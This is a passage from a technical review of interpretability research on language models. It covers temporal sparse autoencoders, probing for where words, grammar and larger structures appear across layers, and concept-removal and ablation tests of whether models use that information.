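Language models' activations fit neither assumption. In the two models Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at each position also rose steadily through the text, as expected if later activations carry more context. When an SAE has too few active features to cover these dimensions, it may describe two nearly identical activations with different sets of features, which breaks up a smooth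 path of activations.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention step builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an SAE describes the rest. In a simple children's story, features from standard SAEs grouped tokens mostly by word, putting every "and" together, while the predictable part grouped neighbouring tokens into what looked like events. Lubana and colleagues also had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event. Standard SAE features showed little of this pattern.

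Part of that result follows from the method. The predictable part is a blend of earlier tokens, so nearby tokens have similar predictable parts whatever the text is about. Two tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, on average, than two tokens from different events. Showing that the boundaries themselves matter would require comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some on the same side of a boundary and some on opposite sides. Finding where one event ends and the next begins also doesn't identify what either event is.

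The result on misleading sentences is harder to explain by blending. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although most readers first take it for a noun. The predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard SAE features followed the misleading one.

A standard SAE can learn features that last, despite the independence assumption. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after a standard feature becomes active, later activations stay further than usual along its direction. The effect faded more slowly in real documents than in texts pieced together from unrelated sentences, so some of it depends on the wider context. The activations contain information about the path, but a standard SAE's training does not reward using it. Even the path over the last few words contains some of this information. *Trajectory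 Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that the recent course of a model's activations helps predict how hard people find a word to process, beyond how predictable the word is.

### Features trained to stay the same

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the basic design of the SAE and changed its training. They reason that what a passage is about stays fairly constant from one token to the next, while grammar changes quickly. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, and a feature for plural nouns should be active only at words such as "plants". Training works as follows:

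1. The researchers divide about 16,000 features into a high-level group (20%) and a low-level group (80%).
2. The high-level group has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself.
3. Both groups together have to reconstruct it again, so the low-level group learns to supply what the first group left out.
4. An additional penalty pushes the high-level features at each token to resemble those at the token before.

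The simplest way to satisfy the fourth requirement alone would be to make the high-level features identical everywhere. To prevent this, the penalty compares tokens from many different texts at once. Let zₜ be the high-level features at one token, and s the cosine similarity between two lists of features. The main part of the penalty is

−log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

where j runs over all the texts in the batch, including the token's own. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the preceding token and 0.1 to the token from the other text gives a penalty of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, it rises to 0.69. The features therefore have to be stable within a text and different between texts.

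Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on exam questions from many subjects. The high-level features grouped tokens by subject and by the question they came from, while the low-level features grouped them by part of speech, and probes confirmed this division. A comparison SAE with the same 20:80 split but no penalty for changing between tokens didn't show the division, because nearly all the information the probes could use was in its first group. The specialisation therefore comes from the penalty and not just the split.

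The SAE was trained without labels showing which tokens were nouns or which questions were about medicine, so in one sense it discovered the division. But the researchers decided in advance that there would be two groups, how large each would be, and that one would change slowly. The balance between the groups depends on those decisions. With a 50:50 split, probe accuracy rose by 0.09 for the source question and fell by 0.08 for part of speech. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour had a similar effect (up 0.11 and down 0.10). Success at identifying the source question is also unsurprising, since the penalty favours features that distinguish one text from another.

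Temporal SAEs are built to separate slowly changing information from quickly changing information, a division that only partly matches the one between meaning and grammar. Topic turns out to fall mostly on the slow side and part of speech mostly on the fast side. But the meanings of individual words change at every token, and some grammatical information lasts much longer. Solinsky and Pakhomov found the plural from "birds" spreading across a whole clause, and the correct reading of "The old man the boat" appeared in the slowly changing part of the activations.

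Luo and colleagues let the data determine how long each feature lasts. Feature j has a stored value that combines its previous value with its new strength aⱼ:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Training sets λⱼ to the value between 0 and almost 1 that best reconstructs the activations. If λⱼ is 0.9, 35% of a value remains after ten tokens without new input. If it is 0.5, about 0.1% remains. Most features were fast and a few were slow, but they did not divide naturally into two groups. The slowest features identified the subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels, which supports the link between slowness and topic. They also tended to activate at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features tended to activate at nouns, the opposite of what a simple contrast between meaning and grammar would suggest.

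Luo and colleagues also trained a temporal SAE and found that its high-level and low-level features did not clearly differ in how long they lasted. In the small model Pythia-160M, the high-level features changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had measured in the same model.

The stored values raise the same question as Liu's decoder. Because the memory is in the tool, a slow feature can indicate the subject of a text at a token where the model's own activation no longer contains it. Luo and colleagues think their slow features last partly because of stored values and partly because of new activity that reflects context the model has kept.

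None of these SAEs has yet isolated a narrative schema, and penalising features for changing may not be the way to do it. In the restaurant script, the setting stays the same while the customer orders, eats and pays. A feature for restaurants could stay constant and avoid the penalty, but a feature for paying would incur it by switching on partway through. The penalty therefore favours features that represent a story's topic over those that track its sequence of events.

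## Whether words, grammar and larger structures sit at different depths

According to the hierarchy view, language models represent words in their early layers, grammar in later ones and larger structures deeper still. Researchers usually test this by training the same kind of probe on every layer and comparing the scores. But there are several ways to infer from the scores where a model represents something, and they sometimes give different answers.

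### The order found in BERT

In 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* assigned a depth to each kind of linguistic information in two ways. One was to train a probe on a weighted average of the activations from all layers, with the weights learned together with the task. Layers with large weights were evidently the most useful.

The other was to train a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The first probe received only BERT's input vectors, the next received those and layer 1, and so on. The gain from adding layer l is

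Δ(l) = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l − 1

and the expected layer is the average depth at which the gains occur:

E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose a model has three layers, and probes score 80% with the input vectors alone, then 88%, 90% and 90% as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added in turn. The gains are 8, 2 and 0 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 1.2. Because each probe also uses all the earlier layers, information that stays in the activations produces no further gain. The expected layer therefore measures where information becomes available rather than where it is easiest to read.

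The resulting order was part of speech, grammatical structure, names of people and places, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This is close to the order of the classical pipeline.

The study also gives reasons to be cautious about the expected layer. With the input vectors alone, before any layer had processed the sentence, the probe already got 89% of the part-of-speech tags right. The formula leaves out this score, as it does the 80% in the example, so the expected layer for part of speech describes only the minority of cases that need context, such as "walk". On the tasks closest to meaning, gains came from nearly all layers, and an average describes such a spread poorly. An expected layer of 12 can come from a single gain at layer 12 or from equal gains at layers 1 to 23.

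*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in Dutch, but even part-of-speech information was spread over different parts of the network.

### Short and long contexts

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the BERT results but disputed their interpretation. The tasks differ in how much text they involve as well as in how abstract they are. Recognising "New York" as a name involves two neighbouring words, while a verb and its subject may be ten words apart. The researchers call this distance the context length, and found that for several tasks the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

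The lengths of the examples in a dataset can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose the expected layer for links between words, such as verb and subject, is 3 when the words are close together and 6 when they are far apart, while the expected layer for names is 4 when they are short and 7 when they are long. Names are deeper at either length. But in a dataset of distant links and short names, the links average 6 and the names 4, so the links seem deeper. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. Names had the deeper expected layer in every length range when compared with links in the same range, but links had the deeper one when they spanned nine or more tokens and the names spanned three to five.

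They also compared pairs of tasks after giving both the same mix of context lengths. In one comparison, the difference in expected layer shrank by 86%. In another, where the difference had been close to zero, it grew more than fiftyfold. By varying the mix of lengths separately for each of seven tasks, they could produce 196 different orderings of the tasks.

Still, 196 is a small share of the 5,040 possible orders of seven tasks, so the order in BERT is far from arbitrary. Slobodkin and colleagues also left out part of speech. But context length is likely to be a bigger problem when comparing words, grammar and stories, because it differs much more among them than among the BERT tasks. A story probe may work best in a deep layer only because the relevant sentences are far apart.

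In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used a probe that took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. They found stronger regularities than those across layers, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

### Dictionary words and inflection in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested whether the findings about BERT hold for newer models. It probed 25 models, including BERT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, which is the same for "walked" and "jumped". The table gives the linear probes' English results for BERT and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

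| Model and property | Measure | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, dictionary word | Accuracy | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT, dictionary word | Selectivity | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| BERT, inflection | Accuracy | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT, inflection | Selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Pythia, dictionary word | Accuracy | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
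| Pythia, dictionary word | Selectivity | −0.2 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Pythia, inflection | Accuracy | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Pythia, inflection | Selectivity | 1.7 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 48.4 |

Li and Subramani conclude from probe accuracy that a word's dictionary form is easiest to read in a model's first layers and becomes steadily harder to read in later ones, while its inflection is about equally easy to read at every depth. This holds for most of their models. Across the 20 models with detailed English results, accuracy on inflection stayed between 89.7% and 98.2% at all five depths.

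Selectivity gives a different result for words. At the start of the Pythia network, the probe identified the dictionary word 98.0% of the time, but it learned random labels just as well. It had apparently memorised "walk" and "walked" separately, without using anything they have in common. Selectivity was highest at the end of the network, where accuracy was lowest. In 16 of the 20 models, accuracy on the dictionary word was highest at the start, but selectivity was not highest there in any of them. A researcher could therefore place dictionary words at either end of Pythia, depending on the measure.

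Accuracy on inflection stayed steady, but Pythia's selectivity rose because accuracy on the random labels fell from 92.5% to 46.9%. At the start, the probe could infer inflection from the word's identity. By the end, the word's identity was much harder to read but inflection was not, so the probe was probably using something that different words share.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found much the same for part of speech. Its probes scored about equally well at most layers, with a slight dip in the last few, but the SAE features that each category relied on changed with depth. Probe scores can therefore stay similar across layers even when the underlying representation changes.

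Words can also be easier to read partway through a model than at the start. In Russian, the linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified the dictionary word 31.5% of the time at the start of the model, 96.0% a quarter of the way through and 69.6% at the end. German and French show the same early jump. Li and Subramani read each word at its last token, and Qwen probably splits many Russian words into several tokens, so the jump fits the evidence that models assemble words from pieces in their first layers.

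### Linear and nonlinear probes

Li and Subramani also trained multilayer probes, which can pick up nonlinear encodings. If a linear probe does as well as these, the information probably lies along directions in the model's activations. If they do much better, it may be present in a more complicated form. A falling linear score could therefore mean either that the model has lost a word's identity or that it has re-encoded it nonlinearly.

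The two types of probe agreed closely on inflection nearly everywhere, but the multilayer probe often did better on dictionary words. Halfway through BERT, it scored 80.8% on these, compared with 66.5% for the linear probe. Li and Subramani conclude that models encode words more nonlinearly in deeper layers.

Their control tasks weaken this conclusion. At the same point in BERT, moving from a linear to a multilayer probe raised accuracy by 14.3 points on real dictionary words and by 20.8 points on random labels, which can only be memorised. Li and Subramani acknowledge that memorisation often accounts for the additional accuracy. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the multilayer probe scored 56.8% and the linear one 74.9%. The multilayer probe had only 64 hidden units for thousands of possible words, so it may have failed because it was too small. The comparison is good evidence that inflection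 is linear, but it doesn't settle what happens to words in deeper layers.

### From single items to analogies

Both properties belong to single words. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, varied how many items a classifier had to relate to one another, using very short texts and Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 28 layers.

| What the classifier predicts | Example | Token it reads | Best layers |
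|---|---|---|---|
| A property of one object, such as being edible | "An apple" | The object | 2–7 |
| Whether two things go together | "A church and organ" | The second item | 8–12 |
| Whether an analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | The fourth item | 10–15 |

One test of two items used people's ratings of how likely an object is to be found in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm or a poker table in a prison. Layer 11 did best on it. In another, the classifier learned from herbivores whether an animal would eat a given food and then had to judge carnivores, or the reverse. The right answer for each food flipped between training and test, so the classifier could not succeed by learning that leaves are usually eaten. Layer 10 did best on this test.

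The invalid analogies also control well for wording. "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg" contains the same words as the valid version, and each half contains a related pair, so only comparing the halves reveals the mistake. But the classifiers for analogies did best at layers only slightly deeper than those for pairs, and Bogdan describes this difference as more subtle than the one between single items and pairs. The sets were small, with 60 rated word pairs and 50 analogies.

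These results support a gradual build-up, but not quite the one in the hierarchy view. All three tasks concern meaning, and grammar did not fit neatly before or between them. The difference between past, present and future was clearest in layers 3 to 5, and the difference between correct phrases and mistakes such as "I are" in layers 3 and 4. Both ranges overlap with the best layers for the meaning of a single object. The difference between simple and perfect tenses, as in "walked" and "has walked", became clearer until layer 14 and stayed clear through the last layer. One grammatical distinction was therefore clearest before most of the meaning tasks, and another only after them. Bogdan considers the grammar tests inconclusive.

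The depths are also hard to compare because the classifiers use activations from different tokens. In "A church and organ", the activation for "organ" can't reflect its relation to "church" until attention has brought information about "church" to that token, so some delay is unavoidable however simple or abstract the relation is. In the analogy data, the best layer differed between tokens even though the labels were the same. For classifiers distinguishing valid analogies from ones with the second and fourth items swapped, it was around layer 10 at the second item and slightly deeper at the fourth.

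### Two peaks and a hundred words of filler

Bogdan repeated several of the tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Accuracy on pairs and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. This two-peak pattern was clearest in what the attention modules and MLPs added at each layer. It appeared in all four tests with pairs or analogies and in none of the tests on the smaller model.

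If a model simply built larger structures on top of smaller ones, it would have no obvious reason to represent the same relation strongly, then weakly, then strongly again. Bogdan suggests that there may be two hierarchies, one for the current phrase and one for the wider text, or that the model uses the wider text to update its first analysis of the phrase. He stresses that both ideas are speculative. The second peak is at about the same relative depth (31% to 41% of the way through the layers) as the single peak for pairs in the small model (29% to 43%), which leaves the earlier peak unexplained. Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the evidence comes from one model of each size, and the large one had also been trained to follow instructions.

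In the deeper half of the large model, accuracy on the attention outputs also zigzagged, sometimes differing a good deal between neighbouring layers. Mostly the same layers scored high or low across different tests, so the zigzag is probably not just noise.

Bogdan also tested what happens to information from earlier in a text. He put the same filler, about 100 words long, after each short text and trained classifiers on the activation at the filler's last word, "explore". The filler is a vague passage about pondering an issue, so it gives no clue to whether an apple appeared earlier. Accuracy was still well above chance, but the classifiers worked best at deeper layers than they had without the filler. Putting the filler before the short text instead had almost no effect. The shift therefore depends on the distance between the relevant words and the token that the classifier reads, not on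 the total length of the text.

The strongest evidence against a simple hierarchy is that the same fact can be clearest at different depths as the text continues. Whether an apple is edible is as local a fact as any in the study, yet it was clearest in the early layers at the word "apple" and in deeper layers a hundred words later. Bogdan concludes that deep layers can compress information from far back without making it more abstract. In the 80-layer model, this older information was strongest around layer 35, which is still less than halfway through.

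De Langis and colleagues' coherence probes were less accurate at the end of the story than at the target sentence. The filler test suggests that changing the probed position can also change which layer works best. A story probed at its last token is therefore likely to appear to sit in a later layer than a word probed at its own token, even if both are equally simple for the model.

### How many neurons a concept needs

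Depth may also affect how a model represents something. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed seven Pythia models for more than 100 properties, limiting each probe to k neurons. If a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property. If the score rises sharply with k, the information is distributed over several neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers combined several neurons to recognise compound expressions such as "social security", which mean something different from their parts. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases. If one neuron responds to "social security" and "prime factors", and another to "social security" and "apple pie", only "social security" makes both respond, so their sum identifies it even though neither neuron does alone. In a real model, the sum of three such neurons separated "social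 security" almost perfectly from all other combinations of tokens they observed.

In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed to respond only to a particular kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so it did more than recognise a word. Fixing the French neuron at zero made the smallest model 8% worse at predicting French text and left its predictions for other texts almost unchanged. The equivalent change made the largest model only 0.2% worse at predicting French text.

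Compound words and text types differ in more than depth, so the result doesn't establish that words need many neurons and larger structures only one. There are a huge number of possible two-word phrases, and only one can end at any given token, so a model can let phrases share neurons with little risk of confusion. Text types are fewer, and several can apply at once, since a text can be both French and a legal document. These differences could explain the result even if depth had no effect.

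Parts of speech did not correspond neatly to single neurons either. In the largest Pythia model, one neuron in layer 8 responded to all passive verbs but also to neighbouring prepositions, and one in layer 9 responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. A probe that needs several neurons may also be detecting a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" by combining one neuron each for living people, women and soccer players. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their probes cannot detect features that the model builds up over several layers. This limitation would matter most for stories.

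### Why the best layer is a poor guide to location

Information can remain in a model's activations long after the model computes it, so the layer with the highest probing accuracy can come well after the layer where the information first became decodable. Researchers often report the highest-accuracy layer as the place where the model represents something. If part of speech becomes decodable at layer 3 with 94% accuracy and reaches 94.5% at layer 20, they would report layer 20, although accuracy has barely changed since layer 3.

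Such flat curves are common, and the clearest examples come from studies of other concepts, where the same difficulty arises. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) probed two models for the ethical framework behind a written argument. The best layer was 63 of 81 in a Llama model and 17 of 81 in a Qwen model, but 26 of the Llama layers and 14 of the Qwen layers were almost as good. Layer 50 in Llama, for example, had an error of 0.1241, compared with 0.1234 at layer 63.

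The best layer can also depend on the measure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), layer 23 had the best detection score in both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model, but its margin of error overlapped with those of most neighbouring layers. When measured by how much usable information each layer contains, the best layer was 28 in the smaller model and 18 in the larger one.

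When a test is so easy that probes at several layers score perfectly, the choice of best layer among them is arbitrary. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that the best layer for detecting false answers in Llama was layer 14 on one set of natural questions and layer 28 on an artificial set, where probes at several late layers scored perfectly.

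Comparing levels by their best-scoring layer can be unreliable. Probes for word identity and inflection often score close to 100%, so many layers may be almost tied for the best score. Probes for stories may barely beat their baselines, so chance may decide which layer scores highest, as in McGovern and colleagues' test with proverbs.

The expected layer avoids the problem of information that persists across layers, and reporting a range of nearly equal layers avoids the false precision of a single number. Neither method helps when the probes use different tokens or when the contexts differ in length. Even a well-measured location shows only where information can be decoded. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends probing mainly for finding representations, and notes that researchers commonly use the results to shortlist layers for experiments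 that change the model's activations.

### How much of the hierarchy survives

The hierarchy view is right that models need some layers to combine information. Several studies have found that models assemble words split into several tokens in early layers, and Bogdan's small model represented relations between items in deeper layers than the items themselves. The interaction between word and part of speech also grows with depth. But most of this would be expected in any network where attention has to collect information before later steps can combine it.

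There is much weaker evidence that grammar forms a stage between words and meaning. Probes can read inflection and part of speech almost equally well throughout a model, and the grammatical distinctions Bogdan studied were clearest at very different depths. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, favours gradual, overlapping change across layers rather than a strict pipeline.

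*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) provides the most recent evidence for an order. It uses only the geometry of the activations, which avoids some objections to probing. In early layers, the vectors that seem to repel others very often belong to function words such as "the" and "of". This becomes less common with depth, in models from BERT to Llama. The paper interprets the pattern as syntax in early layers and hints of meaning in later ones. But whether a token is a function word is mostly clear from the token itself, so finding this distinction early doesn't show that the model has worked out the grammar of the sentence.

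The hierarchy view has hardly been tested on stories, because there is no probe for narrative schemas. Bigelow and colleagues could read a story's mood from the ninth of 32 layers, which suggests that some information about a story is available before the deep layers. A fair test would compare a story probe with a probe for a single word mentioned equally far back, with both reading the same token. If the word probe also did best in deep layers, the story probe's depth would be evidence of how far back the information was, not how abstract it was.

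## Whether the model uses what probes find

A probe can find information that the model does not use to make its predictions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and every later step depends only on the first. If the second number is high for verbs and low for nouns, a probe can use it to tell verbs from nouns perfectly, but setting it to zero will not change the model's output.

Information that the model doesn't use can be left over from earlier layers, or it can come with another property that the model represents. For example, a model that represents the word "the" also represents a determiner, whether or not it ever uses that category.

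*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing concepts from activations, notes that researchers are often vague about what "using" a concept means. It sets a minimum requirement that a model uses a concept only if its activations and its output both contain information about that concept. Removing the information from the activations therefore tests whether the model uses the concept, but the removal must be precise, because removing other information along with it also lowers performance.

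### Removing part of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure, which they applied to BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear probe for part of speech.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common tag.
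4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output step and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The repetition is necessary because, after one round, a new probe can still find some information about part of speech along other directions. With 45 tags, each round removes up to 45 directions. For BERT, this took 13 rounds and removed 585 of the 768 dimensions in its activations.

Removing that many directions could lower accuracy whatever information they held, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT got 94% right before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

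| Property | Always guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
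| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, although probes could find them easily. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero. Removing grammatical role, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, did the most damage.

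Six properties are very few for a correlation, and the amounts of damage are hard to compare because the number of removed directions ranged from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues make no claims about which property matters more. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend on comparing properties, and it is the clearest example here of information that probes can decode but the model doesn't use.

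Information that BERT doesn't use at the end of the network may still be used in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues also hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, and removed each property from one layer at a time. Information about where a phrase starts then mattered most in layers 5 and 7, and information about where it ends mattered most in layer 6. Part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only in the last layers, so probe accuracy alone would not have shown that it mattered around layer 3.

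Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions mainly for function words. With the word hidden, accuracy on determiners dropped from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns dropped only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". English has few determiners, so knowing that the hidden word is a determiner nearly identifies it, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. The procedure therefore probably removed some information about the identity of common words along with their part of speech, the same confusion that control tasks address in ordinary probing.

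### A narrower removal

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and could not reproduce the main result for the 45 tags. This time the procedure took 17 rounds and removed 765 directions. BERT then predicted 14.6% of words correctly, compared with only 4.9% after losing 765 random directions. By the rule Elazar and colleagues had set, this was no evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

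The control probably explains this result. Directions from successive probes overlap, while random ones hardly do. When the word was hidden, removing 900 learned directions eliminated only 440 of the 760 independent dimensions in the activations. Removing 900 random directions leaves nothing, because each activation has only 768 numbers. The control therefore removed more than the procedure it was meant to check. The same must have been true to some extent in the original experiment, yet removing part of speech still did more damage there than the random removal, which makes that result more impressive.

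Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared two methods that remove far less. Mean projection needs no probe. For each tag c it removes the direction

w_c = (average activation for tag c) − (average activation for all other tags)

which makes 45 directions for 45 tags. It works because of a theorem in *LEACE*, which says that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The reason is that a linear probe's average score for the verbs equals its score for the average verb. If the average verb and the average noun are the same vector, the probe has nothing to go on.

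*LEACE* also derives the smallest linear edit that makes all the averages equal. It replaces an activation h with

h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average of all activations. The matrix W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

| Method | Words right without the 45 tags | Random control | Words right without the 12 tags | Random control |
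|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 14.60% | 4.86% | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 65.39% | 93.85% | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 70.96% | 94.01% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

With the narrower methods, removing random directions barely lowers BERT's accuracy at predicting words, but removing the 45 part-of-speech tags still lowers it by 23 to 29 points. Probe accuracy fell to about 16% after the tags were removed, which confirmed that little linear information about them was left. So BERT uses part of speech to predict words, but much less than the original drop of 82 points suggested. These results come from a single run on one old model.

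Both methods guarantee only that a linear classifier will fail to recover the property. Removing it from a middle layer is less conclusive, because later layers are nonlinear and may recover the property from what remains or recompute it from context. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes on later layers could still recover most of it. *LEACE* describes a stricter test for large language models that erases part of speech at every layer in turn.

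### Zeroing the units that respond to errors

Solinsky and Pakhomov had already found evidence that a model uses its representation of grammatical number, since altering a few features changed its choice of verb. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested grammar much more broadly, with 67 phenomena in English and seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

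Their method borrows from brain research, where scientists find the region for faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared correct sentences with versions that contain one mistake, along the lines of "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A unit here is one of the numbers in an activation at one layer. For every unit they took the size of its value at the last token, ignoring the sign, and computed

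t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages for correct and incorrect sentences, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of sentences. They selected the 1% of units with the highest t, using 500 sentence pairs per phenomenon. Then they set these units to zero and tested on 500 other pairs whether the model still found the correct sentence more probable.

| Units removed | Drop in accuracy, selected units | Drop in accuracy, random units |
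|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

Ablating selected units hurts the model more than ablating random ones in every row, but the difference is small in the last two. Once 5% of units are ablated, the model does badly whichever ones they are. Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never normally takes, so the model may fail because its activations are abnormal. In the fourth row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues address this common worry by using one average over all units instead, but that average can be just as unusual for any particular unit.

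Losses also varied widely around the 7.61-point average. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five models lost 3.9 on average, including DeepSeek, which lost 0.8. Either these models depend on small sets of units to very different degrees, or the method finds the right units in only some of them.

As in BERT, how reliably units responded to a phenomenon was a poor guide to how much they mattered for the model's accuracy. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately on two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. But removing the units did not reduce accuracy significantly more for phenomena whose units were more consistent.

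The study's main claim is that agreement is a real category for the models. Agreement is the matching of forms in phrases such as "these books", "the cats sleep" and "the girl hurt herself". Sets of units for different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their members on average, while agreement sets shared 6% to 8% with sets for other phenomena. To check that the units respond to grammar and not to odd sentences in general, the researchers also selected units by swapping one noun or verb for another, which changes the meaning but breaks no rule. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, slightly less than different types of agreement overlap with each other but more than agreement overlaps with the rest of grammar. The agreement units therefore do not seem to be purely grammatical. The overlaps are also not evidence of use, because the ablations tested each phenomenon only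 with its own units.

### Moving a word's meaning into another sentence

Removing the meaning of a single word is awkward, because it is hard to say what should be left. Researchers can replace it instead, by activation patching. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, recorded a model's activation for "bagel" in "A round bread with a hole is called bagel" and inserted it in place of the activation for "cherry" in "The color of a cherry is". If later layers use the inserted meaning, "brown" should become more likely. For a patch at layer ℓ, the effect is

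Δ(ℓ) = z(patched) − z(original)

where z is the score that the model gives "brown" before it converts scores to probabilities.

Almeida and colleagues wanted to know whether narrow concepts such as "salad" take effect at earlier layers than broad ones such as "dish". They took the five layers with the largest effect for each noun and averaged their positions, giving more weight to larger effects:

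centre = Σ wᵢℓᵢ, with wᵢ = exp Δ(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp Δ(ℓⱼ)

A concept's position is the average position of its nouns. The tests used 892 prompts about animals, food and trees on six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In most cases, the narrower concept came first in roughly 61% to 78% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The trend was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and category on one test and in 14 on another. There were large exceptions for trees, where narrow concepts came first 89% of the time in Gemma-2-9B but only 22% in Llama-2-7B.

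The experiment is better evidence that models use word meanings than that they store those meanings in a particular order. A patch carries over everything the activation contains about bagels, so it doesn't isolate how broad the concept is. Broad and narrow nouns also differ in other ways. Almeida and colleagues found a significant link between the order and how common the words were in 6 of the 12 combinations they could test. Patching single attention heads gave no consistent order, which they take as a sign that each concept is spread over several heads.

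This order is also not direct evidence for or against the hierarchy view, because "salad" and "dish" are both words, and the layers in between do not correspond to a step from words to grammar or from grammar to stories.

### Two moral frames

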